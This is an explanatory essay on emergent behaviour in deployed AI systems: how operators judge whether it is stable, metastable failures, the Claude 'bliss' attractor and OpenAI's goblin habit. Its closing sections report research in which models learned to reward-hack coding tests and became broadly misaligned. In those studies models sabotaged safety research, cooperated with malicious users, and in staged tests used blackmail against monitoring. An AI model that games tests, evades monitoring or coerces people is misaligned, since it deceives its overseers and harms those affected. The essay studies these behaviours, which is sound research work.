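# Emergent behaviour in deployed AI systems and how operators decide whether it is stable

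## What is emergent behaviour in a deployed AI system?

Emergent behaviour is a regular pattern in what an AI system does that nobody specified and that arises from the interaction of its parts, its training, its users or other systems. For example, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after OpenAI launched its GPT‑5.1 model in November 2025, although no engineer had asked for this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training signal intended for one playful, "nerdy" personality, and reports that it spread to conversations where users had not chosen that personality.

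An emergent behaviour has to recur. Language models choose their words partly at random and will produce almost anything once, so a single strange answer does not count. A recurring pattern is emergent if no instruction, training target or line of code called for it, even if an engineer half expected it or can explain it completely afterwards.

The operator of an AI system is the organisation that runs it and can change, restrict or stop it. Often this is the developer, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. A bank that rents a model and builds a customer-service assistant on it is also an operator. It can rewrite the assistant's instructions or switch it off, but it usually cannot retrain the underlying model. Deployment is the use of a system for real work. It can begin well before a public launch, because a company may first use a new model for its own coding and research. A pattern that appears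 when a few hundred employees use the model this way is therefore a pattern in a deployed system.

### How a model comes by its habits

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to follow. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of writing, and what it learns is stored in billions of numbers called weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can yet identify a model's habits by reading them, as a programmer can identify a rule by reading a line of code. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), evaluators therefore mostly have to give such a system selected inputs and observe its outputs, and they will miss some of its behaviour until it is in use.

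After this first training, the developer trains the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers until it produces similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, a scoring program gives each answer a number (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the simplest arrangement, each answer gets a single score as a whole, which allows training to reinforce unplanned habits. Suppose four answers to one question score 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the two 7s happen to mention a goblin. Training makes the two answers above the 6.5 average more likely, including their mention of a goblin, and makes the other two less likely. Over many thousands of rounds, a slight scoring advantage for answers that mention goblins can produce a marked habit of mentioning them, even though the scoring rule was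 meant to reward only wit. Developers also reuse a model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a habit can pass to a successor through the training data.

A system prompt, by contrast, is a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes one from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are plainly relevant. Such a line changes the model's input but not its weights, so the tendency is still there if someone deletes the line. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to delete it.

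To choose between two versions, operators often run an A/B test. They give one version to a random share of users and the other to the rest, then compare the groups on measures such as ratings or return visits. The random split makes the comparison fair, but the test cannot reveal differences that operators don't measure, and they are unlikely to measure something as unexpected as how often a model mentions goblins.

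An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The program passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the result as input, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes between sessions. Both features complicate testing. If steps were independent, an oddity that appears in one answer in a hundred would appear at least once in about 63 per cent of hundred-step tasks. An agent's steps influence each other because, as Richard and colleagues point out, each output becomes the next input. They add that testers are not testing the same system from one week to the next if the agent has a memory, even when nobody has declared a change.

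### One model, a model and its users, many agents

Emergent behaviour arises at three levels, and the level matters to an operator. The simplest is a habit of one model. The goblins are an example. Anyone with access to the model can find the habit by asking it a few thousand questions and counting the words in its answers, with no other system involved. Fixing it means changing the training data and the reward signal.

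A feedback loop between a model and its users is harder to detect in a laboratory because it depends on how users behave. The model's answers affect what users do, and what users do affects later training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT‑4o model that had made it flatter people. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate flattering answers favourably. Tests on the model alone could detect the flattery, but not the process that reinforced it.

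Emergent behaviour can also appear as patterns among many agents. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within the hour, while automated trading programs much simpler than today's agents reacted to one another's orders. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, cite the crash as an example of something that inspecting the components in isolation could not explain.

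Richard and colleagues distinguish slightly different levels, namely the model, the agent (a model plus its tools and memory) and the deployed system (agents together with the people who use them and the organisation around them). They agree on the point that concerns an operator, that some behaviours appear only when the parts are combined and are hard to attribute to any one part. A test that finds no problems in a component is therefore weak evidence about the whole system.

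### Faults, attacks and new versions

An operator that notices odd behaviour will usually suspect a software fault first. A fault is a departure from a specification, and engineers can in principle find the component responsible. OpenAI says a bug in a model usually shows up as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training measurement, either of which points back to a particular change. The goblin habit showed neither sign and developed gradually over several model generations. The distinction is blurred, since one could call the over-generous reward a fault, and OpenAI did remove it. But the habit itself violated no specification, because none had set a limit on goblins.

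Emergent behaviour differs from an attack, in which someone intends the result even though the operator doesn't expect it. For example, an attacker may hide an instruction in a web page so that an agent that reads it sends private files to a stranger. An operator who confuses the two either searches for an intruder who does not exist or investigates a supposed quirk of training while the attacker continues to take data.

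A new version can introduce emergent behaviour, as GPT‑5.1 did, even when the operator has been told the date of the change, what was altered and the intended effect. Release notes can only cover what the developer knew about. Operators therefore have good reason to look for new patterns after a version change, and little reason to dismiss a pattern because it appeared with one.

### The debate over "emergent abilities"

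The word "emergent" has another use in AI research, which causes some confusion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) uses it for abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. This raised the concern that larger models might acquire skills nobody could forecast.

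Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. For example, a test might give credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰. The pass rate is about 0.1 per cent when *p* is 0.5, 11 per cent when it is 0.8, and 60 per cent when it is 0.95. A smooth improvement in accuracy per digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the pass rate. Much of the jump disappears when the scoring gives partial credit.

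That argument is sound for the measures it covers. It does not prove that no ability ever arrives suddenly, and its authors did not claim that it does. Part of the disagreement is now about what "emergence" should mean. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the meaning from complexity science, where emergence refers to new higher-level properties that a simpler theory, with far fewer variables, can describe in place of the detailed mechanism. A steep curve on a chart would not be enough to meet that definition. The dispute has little bearing on deployed systems because it concerned what models of increasing size can do in tests, whereas an operator is concerned with what one particular system keeps doing in use.

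### An older problem

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In his 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul observed that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from their components, and predicted that software would do so increasingly as it grew and spread across networks. He called for tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce unwanted emergent behaviour. Most of his examples came from operating systems and networks, and most involved poor performance or unfair sharing of resources rather than outright failure.

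LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a similar case. In a tree-shaped network, someone unplugs a cable, and someone else sends a message addressed to every machine. The message travels up to the root of the tree and back down. At the loose cable end it reflects and looks like a new message on its way up, so the nearest machine forwards it to the root again. This cycle repeats as fast as the network can carry the message. Every machine works correctly, but the network floods because of two features, electrical reflection and broadcasting, that nobody had considered together.

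Mogul also used the example of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed two days later. Plus' *Millennial wobbles* explains that the designers expected a crowd walking at random to move the bridge slightly, but did not expect this movement to change how people walked, which made the bridge move more.

In *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student responses to Mogul's paper, Gomez (2009) doubted that emergent behaviour in software was a new subject. Gomez argued that ants and drivers act without a view of the whole, but the author of a piece of software usually has one, so an architect who fails to predict a system's behaviour has just built a buggy system. This objection is weaker for AI than it was for the software of 2009, because no author of a language model has such a view.

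"Emergent" could describe a property of the system or only our ignorance of it. Kopetz and colleagues take the first view. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if explaining it requires concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation, regardless of what the observer knows. Their example is deadlock in a seat-reservation program. One type of process reserves access to the money and then to the seat, while another reserves the seat first and then the money. Each type runs without fault when it is the only type running. When both types run together, eventually one process holds the money and waits for the seat while another holds the seat and waits for the money, so neither can ever proceed. Kopetz and colleagues count this deadlock as emergent even though computer scientists have understood it completely since about 1970.

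Rushby takes the opposite view in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*. He argues that the causes of emergent misbehaviour "all come down to ignorance", and that a quality stops being emergent once someone explains it. He shows how even careful engineers can miss an interaction. They verify that components A and B together deliver property P, and that A and C together deliver property Q. C then disturbs A and B in a way nobody considered, so P fails even though A and B work correctly and C still does what Q requires. He says this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

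The definition from Kopetz and colleagues is more useful to an operator, because a behaviour still counts as emergent after someone explains it. After OpenAI found the cause of its goblins, they were still a pattern that nobody had specified, and GPT‑5.5, which was already in training by then, still had them. Rushby's account is a better guide to where to look. He names requirements nobody thought to write down, component behaviours nobody has seen, and interactions nobody considered.

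He also remarks that emergence can be good as well as bad. Kopetz and colleagues describe networks in which computers compare their clocks and correct them to a shared time. Any single clock can fail, but the shared time stays reliable if fewer than a third of the clocks are faulty, and engineers depend on this emergent property. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that computer scientists have often associated emergence with bugs, while researchers in deep learning, the branch of AI that produced language models, tolerate it.

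An unexpected behaviour shows that the tests missed something, which is a reason to investigate, but it is not necessarily unacceptable. Acceptability needs a separate judgement, which Richard and colleagues say should rest on three things for military systems: a statement of what must hold for the system's intended use, evidence about what the system does, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system as people will really use it. An authority, typically outside the team that ran the tests, then weighs the result against operational need, cost and schedule to decide whether to put the system into service.

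## What does it mean to call a behaviour stable?

Operators often justify leaving an unexpected behaviour alone by calling it stable. People use the word for four different claims: that the behaviour persists, that its frequency stays within limits, that it returns to those limits after a disturbance, and that engineers understand its cause well enough to predict it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a behaviour when the others are not.

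Suppose a bank's customer-service assistant starts opening some answers with an apology, although nobody instructed it to. The bank can show that the habit persists by finding it again next month, but this is weak evidence of stability, because a habit that doubles in frequency every month also persists. The bank has to count the apologies to show that their frequency stays within limits. If between 3 and 5 per cent of answers open with an apology in each of twelve weeks, the bank has a baseline (a record of past behaviour to compare new figures with) and a fair idea of next week's figure. But if nothing unusual happened in those twelve weeks, the baseline is poor evidence of how often the assistant will apologise in a week when something unusual does happen.

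Recovery is harder to establish, because something has to go wrong first or someone has to disturb the system on purpose. Suppose the bank's payment system fails for a day, thousands of customers complain, and the share of answers with an apology rises to 15 per cent. If the share falls back below 5 per cent within the week and nobody has changed the assistant, the bank has seen the habit recover once, from one kind of disturbance. The share might instead stay at 15 per cent after the complaints stop, perhaps because the assistant's memory is now full of notes about upset customers, and the bank could not have predicted that from the twelve steady weeks.

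The best test of an explanation is a prediction that could have failed. If the bank thinks the assistant apologises whenever a message contains a complaint, it can predict how much a new complaints form will raise the rate of apologies, and then check. A good explanation can also show that a system is not stable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and service emulators so that an engineer can predict when an online service becomes vulnerable to a self-sustaining collapse.

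The most useful definition for an operator is that a behaviour is stable if, under stated operating conditions, it stays within known limits and returns to them after a disturbance. These conditions are the model version, instructions, tools, users, scale and other systems involved. Persistence alone is not enough to call a behaviour stable. An explanation of the behaviour is a reason to expect stability beyond the recorded period, but a behaviour can be stable before anyone has explained it.

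### Stable is not the same as acceptable

The bank still has to decide whether to let its assistant go on apologising. Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, separated two questions that factories tended to treat as one. The first is whether a process is predictable, meaning that someone can use past experience to forecast, within limits, how it will vary. The second is whether its products meet their specification. The limits depend on the process itself, while the specification depends on what somebody needs the product to do.

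If a machine is meant to cut rods to 100 millimetres, give or take one, but every rod it cuts, day after day, is between 102 and 103 millimetres long, its output is predictable but unusable. The machine needs a different setting, and closer monitoring will not help. A second machine might have kept every rod within the specification so far, while its average length varies from day to day for no reason anyone can find. That machine needs an investigation, because nothing in its record rules out a bad batch tomorrow. Shewhart's control charts help to distinguish ordinary variation from a change in the process, but they only address whether output is predictable, not whether it meets the specification.

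An AI system's behaviour can also be stable without being acceptable. A medical assistant might give a wrong dose in 1 per cent of its answers every week, for a reason its engineers fully understand, and return quickly to that rate after every disturbance. Its behaviour would be stable in all four senses, but nobody should accept it. Conversely, an operator may reasonably tolerate a habit whose frequency it cannot predict, such as a changing choice of greeting, if the habit would be harmless at any frequency.

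Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "within limits", which can refer to what an assistant has done or to what it is allowed to do. The bank's range of 3 to 5 per cent describes how often its assistant has opened answers with an apology, whereas a rule capping such answers at 2 per cent would be a decision about how often it may. If the bank copies the observed range into its rule, it accepts the habit without anyone having judged it.

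### Attractors, and two copies of Claude in conversation

Mathematicians describe recovery precisely using the idea of an attractor, which is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from many different starting points. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back after a small push. A tray with two hollows has two attractors, and a hard enough push sends the marble over the ridge into the other hollow, where it stays. An attractor can also be a cycle that repeats indefinitely. Calling something an attractor does not imply that the system has a purpose or that anyone benefits.

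The best-known example from a language model comes from the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of the model to exchange messages and gave them a minimal opening instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most of the conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or blank space standing for silence. In a sample of 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

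Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. The figure of 90 to 100 per cent is for talk of consciousness. The company said only that "most" of the open conversations reached the later, blissful stage.

The researchers also saw the state in automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. The model began by planning a covert network with darknet nodes and untraceable payments, and ended by writing short Buddhist phrases. When the two copies in an open conversation could end it, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

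These results support part of the claim that the state is an attractor, since conversations reached it from very different openings. But reaching it depended heavily on the setup. Most task-based conversations did not get there within 50 turns, and open ones generally did so only when neither copy could end the conversation. There is less evidence that conversations return to the state after being disturbed. Anthropic's account of these conversations includes no experiment in which someone interrupted blissful exchanges with an unrelated request and counted how many drifted back.

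Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the conversations become blissful because the model has a slight bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss, too small to notice in an ordinary answer, which grows as each copy builds on what the other has just written. The essay compares this to an image generator that repeatedly works from its own output until a slight bias becomes caricature. If each turn made a theme 10 per cent more prominent, for example, it would be about 17 times as prominent after 30 turns. The proposal fits the fact that conversations of seven turns rarely became blissful. Researchers could test it directly by weakening the bias through training, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the conversations still became blissful.

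Later models provide an uncontrolled version of that test, since much else changed between them too. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The bliss state appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those of models from the 4.5 generation onwards. The bias and the bliss state declined together, as we would expect if the essay's explanation is right.

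The conversations still lost direction. They ended in exchanges of single emoji in 66 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57 per cent for Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. Whether the behaviour persisted therefore depends on how one describes it. Spiritual bliss disappeared within a few versions, but two copies with no outside task still tended to lose direction and repeat themselves across the models Anthropic compared.

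### Healthy until something breaks

Software engineers have studied systems that stay within their limits for months and then fail to recover from a minor upset. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed a framework for such cases, based on years of experience with large networks of computers, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) extended it. The framework has three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the load is higher, and the system copes as long as nothing goes wrong. In the metastable failure state, the system stays overloaded after the trigger (the event that started the trouble) has gone, because the overload has effects that sustain it.

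A database with a retry rule is the standard illustration. Suppose the database can handle 300 queries a second, and the application using it retries each failed query once. Normal demand is 280 queries a second, so the database keeps up and response times are good. Then a network fault cuts the connection for a few seconds.

When the connection returns, a backlog of queries is waiting. New queries join the back of the queue and time out before the database reaches them, so the application counts them as failed and sends them again. The load is now 280 first attempts plus 280 repeats, or 560 queries a second, on a database that can handle 300. The queue grows, and the database spends its time on queries that have already timed out. Nearly every query therefore fails and produces a repeat, which keeps the load at 560. The service stays down even though the network fault is over and every component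 is working as its designers intended.

At a normal demand of 140 queries a second, the same fault would raise the load to at most 280. The database could clear its backlog at 20 queries a second until answers arrived in time again and the repeats stopped. The boundary is at 150, because doubling that demand gives 300, the database's capacity. In general, if the capacity is *C* and the application repeats each failed query up to *r* times, the system can recover unaided from any such fault only while demand is below *C*/(1 + *r*). With three repeats instead of one, the boundary drops to 75.

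Engineers add retries to reduce failures. If one query in a hundred fails by chance, and failures are independent, a single retry reduces the failure rate to one in ten thousand. Retries improve the everyday error rate, which operators watch, but they also narrow the range of demand in which the database can recover, which operators may never have calculated. On an ordinary day, the error rate and the response time can look equally good at 140 and at 280.

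Operators often run a system in the vulnerable state deliberately, because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, deals with 90 per cent of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. They also found that vulnerability is a matter of degree. Whether a trigger makes a system fail depends on how close the system already is to failing, how large the trigger is and how long it lasts.

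Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports, more than 600 according to the slides for Huang (2022), to find out how common these failures are. They listed 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, and about 35 per cent of the incidents involved a spike in load. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. In more than 55 per cent of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by refusing some requests.

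The survey can't be used to estimate a rate for all systems, because companies publish reports mainly on their worst outages. The reports were also often so brief that the researchers had to judge what had kept a system down, and they marked several entries as merely plausible. The most informative figure is for Amazon, whose cloud service had 15 major outages in a decade, at least four of which fitted the pattern.

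Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that this work describes the symptoms but not the cause. They trace the failures to loops between components that are stabilising on their own. In the retry example, the application resends a lost query and the database works through its backlog. Each response is sensible, but together they keep the system from settling. In their simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per step, demand was 30, and clients repeated unanswered requests every four steps. The backlog cleared after a modest surge, but after a larger one it kept growing even though demand had returned to 30.

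This account leads to different repairs. The usual remedy is to turn customers away, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the failure also disappears if clients wait longer after each unsuccessful attempt, or if the server handles new requests before repeats. The account also covers failures that do not look like overload. At a large gaming platform, the number of active servers rose and fell without settling, and an operator who equated metastable failure with persistently high load could have missed it.

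Running in a vulnerable state can still be acceptable. In slides that include the heading "Being Metastable is OK", Charapko (2024) sets three conditions: the operator understands the system and its workload, the design resists triggers, and the vulnerable components have protection. An operator that meets them has a case for accepting the risk but would be wrong to report the system as stable.

### Damping and reinforcing feedback

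Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since similar problems are known in control engineering, health care and operations research. These fields all deal with feedback, in which the result of a process affects the process itself. Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* uses feedback to classify emergent behaviour in general.

Fromm's simplest type of emergence has no feedback from the whole to its parts, as in a clock. In what he calls weak emergence, the parts produce a pattern that then influences them. The result is stable if this influence is damping, meaning that it counteracts deviations. In one of his examples, a shortage raises the price of a good, and the higher price reduces demand and attracts supply. The result is unstable if the influence is reinforcing, meaning that it enlarges deviations, as when people buy a share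 because others are buying it. Fromm classes fads, market bubbles and sudden shifts in opinion as unstable.

Many systems have both kinds. In a stock market, imitation pushes a rising price higher until it deters buyers. Fromm puts such cases in a further type, multiple emergence, and expects them to fluctuate. His last type, strong emergence, covers properties that nobody could derive from the parts even in principle. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that researchers do not agree on these divisions, and treats multiple emergence mainly as an acknowledgement that real systems often show several types at once.

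The distinction between damping and reinforcement is useful even without the rest of the scheme. The retry rule reinforces an overload, while a rule that makes clients wait longer before each retry damps it. User ratings reinforced the flattery in GPT‑4o. In the case of the apologies, the bank can ask what would bring the figure down if it rose. If the only safeguard is that an engineer might notice, the assistant itself has no damping, and the steady record may just mean that nothing has disturbed it yet.

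Reinforcing feedback does not always die out, however. Fromm also describes how small early advantages grew until VHS tapes and the QWERTY keyboard dominated their markets and stayed dominant for a long time. A behaviour that has lasted for years may have grown through reinforcement until it could grow no further, so its persistence is poor evidence that it would have stayed small.

### What carries over to language models

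In the database example, load and capacity have the same unit, so an engineer can compare 280 with 150 and know which state the system is in before anything breaks. Language models have no single agreed measure of their operating state. An operator can count words, have another model sort conversations by topic, or record how conversations end, and these measures can lead to different conclusions. In the conversations between copies of Claude, an operator counting spiritual themes would have concluded that the behaviour vanished, while one measuring repetition would have concluded that it continued. Nobody has a figure comparable to the 150 that would show how close a model is to a lasting change in its behaviour.

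Recovery can also mean different things, depending on where the disturbance is stored. Within a conversation, a model's weights stay fixed and only the accumulated text changes, so starting a new conversation clears the disturbance. This doesn't work if an agent has saved notes to its memory, or if the developer has used the conversations to train the next version. The disturbance then survives outside the conversation, and the operator has to find and remove it there.

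The engineering results apply almost unchanged to the software around a model. Agents call tools over a network, and when those calls fail, the programs that run the agents often repeat them. An operator can calculate a safe load for this software, as for any database. For the model's habits, the three states suggest a test in which the operator disturbs the system on purpose, removes the disturbance, and checks whether the behaviour returns to its earlier range.

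A successful test supports a claim only about the disturbances and conditions it included. Farahbakhsh and colleagues make this limit explicit by proving each result against a specified "adversary", meaning a defined set of shocks. "The database is stable" is incomplete, because it is true at 140 queries a second and false at 280. A complete statement would be that the database recovers from a brief network fault while demand stays below 150 queries a second and the application repeats each failed query no more than once. An engineer who wants to allow three repeats can then see that the statement no longer applies. Similarly, the 2025 finding about Claude concerns two copies of Opus 4 with an open-ended instruction, about 30 turns and no way to leave. The state became rare or disappeared when Anthropic changed the opening, gave the copies a way to leave or used a different model.

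## When does a harmless habit turn out to be an early sign of something worse?

A harmless habit may come from a process that will do harm later. The habit is called a precursor if that process goes on to produce a larger, unintended behaviour. An operator usually sees only the habit and has to infer what the process is doing. The goblins in ChatGPT are a useful first case because OpenAI published figures from several stages of its investigation.

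### How the goblins multiplied

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT‑5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI says the increase did not look especially alarming at the time.

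That was a reasonable view. A rise of 175 per cent means that mentions of goblins became 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI has not given an absolute rate. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 would have done so afterwards, and most readers would never have seen one.

A few months later, with GPT‑5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI broke the count down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension, accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

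The system prompt could explain some of the whimsy, but not why it kept increasing, so the investigators looked at training. They compared how each reward signal had scored answers to the same task with and without creature words. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. They then tracked creature mentions through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only in the Nerdy one.

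OpenAI attributes the growth to a feedback loop in which the reward made the tic more common in the answers the model generated during training, and fine-tuning on some of those answers made it more common still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found more mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons than expected, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

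OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which made goblins less common in GPT‑5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT‑5.5 was already in training. It never offered the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT‑5.4 had, so retiring the personality had not stopped training from producing the habit in a later model.

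OpenAI has good evidence of where the habit began, but weaker evidence of how much each step contributed. Its account describes no experiment that retrained a model with one step of the loop removed, so it doesn't show whether the reward alone would have produced the goblins in GPT‑5.5.

### What could OpenAI have seen in November 2025?

In retrospect, four signs showed that the goblin habit was growing: it increased across releases, was concentrated in one segment of use, spread beyond the condition in which training had rewarded it, and reinforced itself through the training data.

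In November, only a single increase was visible, which fits a one-off shift as well as the start of a trend. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT‑5.1, so running the same word count on older models' answers might have produced a longer series. Single changes of this size also seem to be fairly common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across successive GPT‑5 models. Between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, the frequency of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An operator who fully investigated every such change would always have an investigation under way.

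OpenAI could probably have detected that the habit was concentrated in one personality by counting words and checking which personality each user had chosen, though it reports this breakdown only for GPT‑5.4. Concentration alone is not worrying, since a pirate personality should account for most uses of "arr", but it helps investigators decide where to look for a cause.

Transfer is harder to spot, because someone has to suspect a particular condition before testing what happens without it. In November OpenAI didn't yet suspect one. Once it did, it could compare samples from different points in training. A company that rents the model can't do that, but it can run the model with and without its own instructions to see whether a habit persists. If a habit has transferred, switching off the feature it came from won't remove it.

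The loop is the sign that best predicts how the next model will behave. By November OpenAI knew which word to search for and could easily have searched the data intended for later models. It is unclear whether that search would have found much, because the published search concerns GPT‑5.5. But it could have changed the outcome by leading OpenAI to filter the data before GPT‑5.5 began training. The filter OpenAI did apply came after training had begun, which was too late.

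None of the four signs is related to harm. Without intervention, the goblin process would presumably have kept producing more goblins, and nobody has reported that it produced anything else. It would be more serious if training a model in one narrow habit also changed its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, which is possible.

### When a narrow habit changes other behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a case in 2025, and later in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o only on requests for Python code, 6,000 in all, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour at odds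 with what a model's developers and users want.

How often it happens depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20 per cent rate came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that any rate also depends on which model judges the answers and what cutoff it uses. Even 6 per cent is remarkable for a model whose extra training consisted entirely of programming exercises.

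Betley's group also tried a version of the training examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The answers again contained security holes, but the broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone could not explain it. It also mattered whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user or doing as the user asked.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. During its initial training, a model learns from text by and about all sorts of characters, including malicious ones, and it can continue text in the style of any of them. When the model is then fine-tuned to give harmful answers, the simplest adjustment may be to make a malicious character's way of writing more likely in general, which also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour.

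If this is right, it may explain why the goblin metaphors didn't lead to anything worse. Whimsical metaphors usually appear in playful writing, and playful writers don't usually encourage crime. An operator might therefore ask what else tends to accompany a new habit in human writing, though I would not expect the answer to settle much on its own.

Training on material with nothing malicious in it has also caused emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Anders Woodruff in which training on aesthetic preferences was enough to produce it.

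The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT‑4o, then trained 12 openly available models on the same kind of insecure code, training each one twice with different random seeds. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned both times. Three others did so in only one of their two runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of each model saved during training, and found that the models had on average acquired 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill before any broader misalignment showed. In one run of DeepSeek‑V3.1, the largest model, the last copy without broader misalignment was saved at step 8 of 40. The narrow habit was therefore an early sign that left time to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. That holds for a developer who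 tests for it at every stage, but one who has not noticed the narrow habit has no reason to stop early.

### Cheating on tests, and what the training prompt said about it

Insecure code was an artificial choice of training data, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, began with reward hacking, a habit that models pick up in ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The researchers told a model about such tricks, either in its prompt or through specially written documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's production training.

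The models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misalignment.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced both results with Llama‑3.3‑70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. They then measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

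Across five training runs, the models that learned to cheat under an ordinary prompt had combined misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. In other runs, the prompt also said, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Those models cheated too, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. An operator who only counted how often each model cheated would have had little chance of telling which models had become more broadly misaligned.

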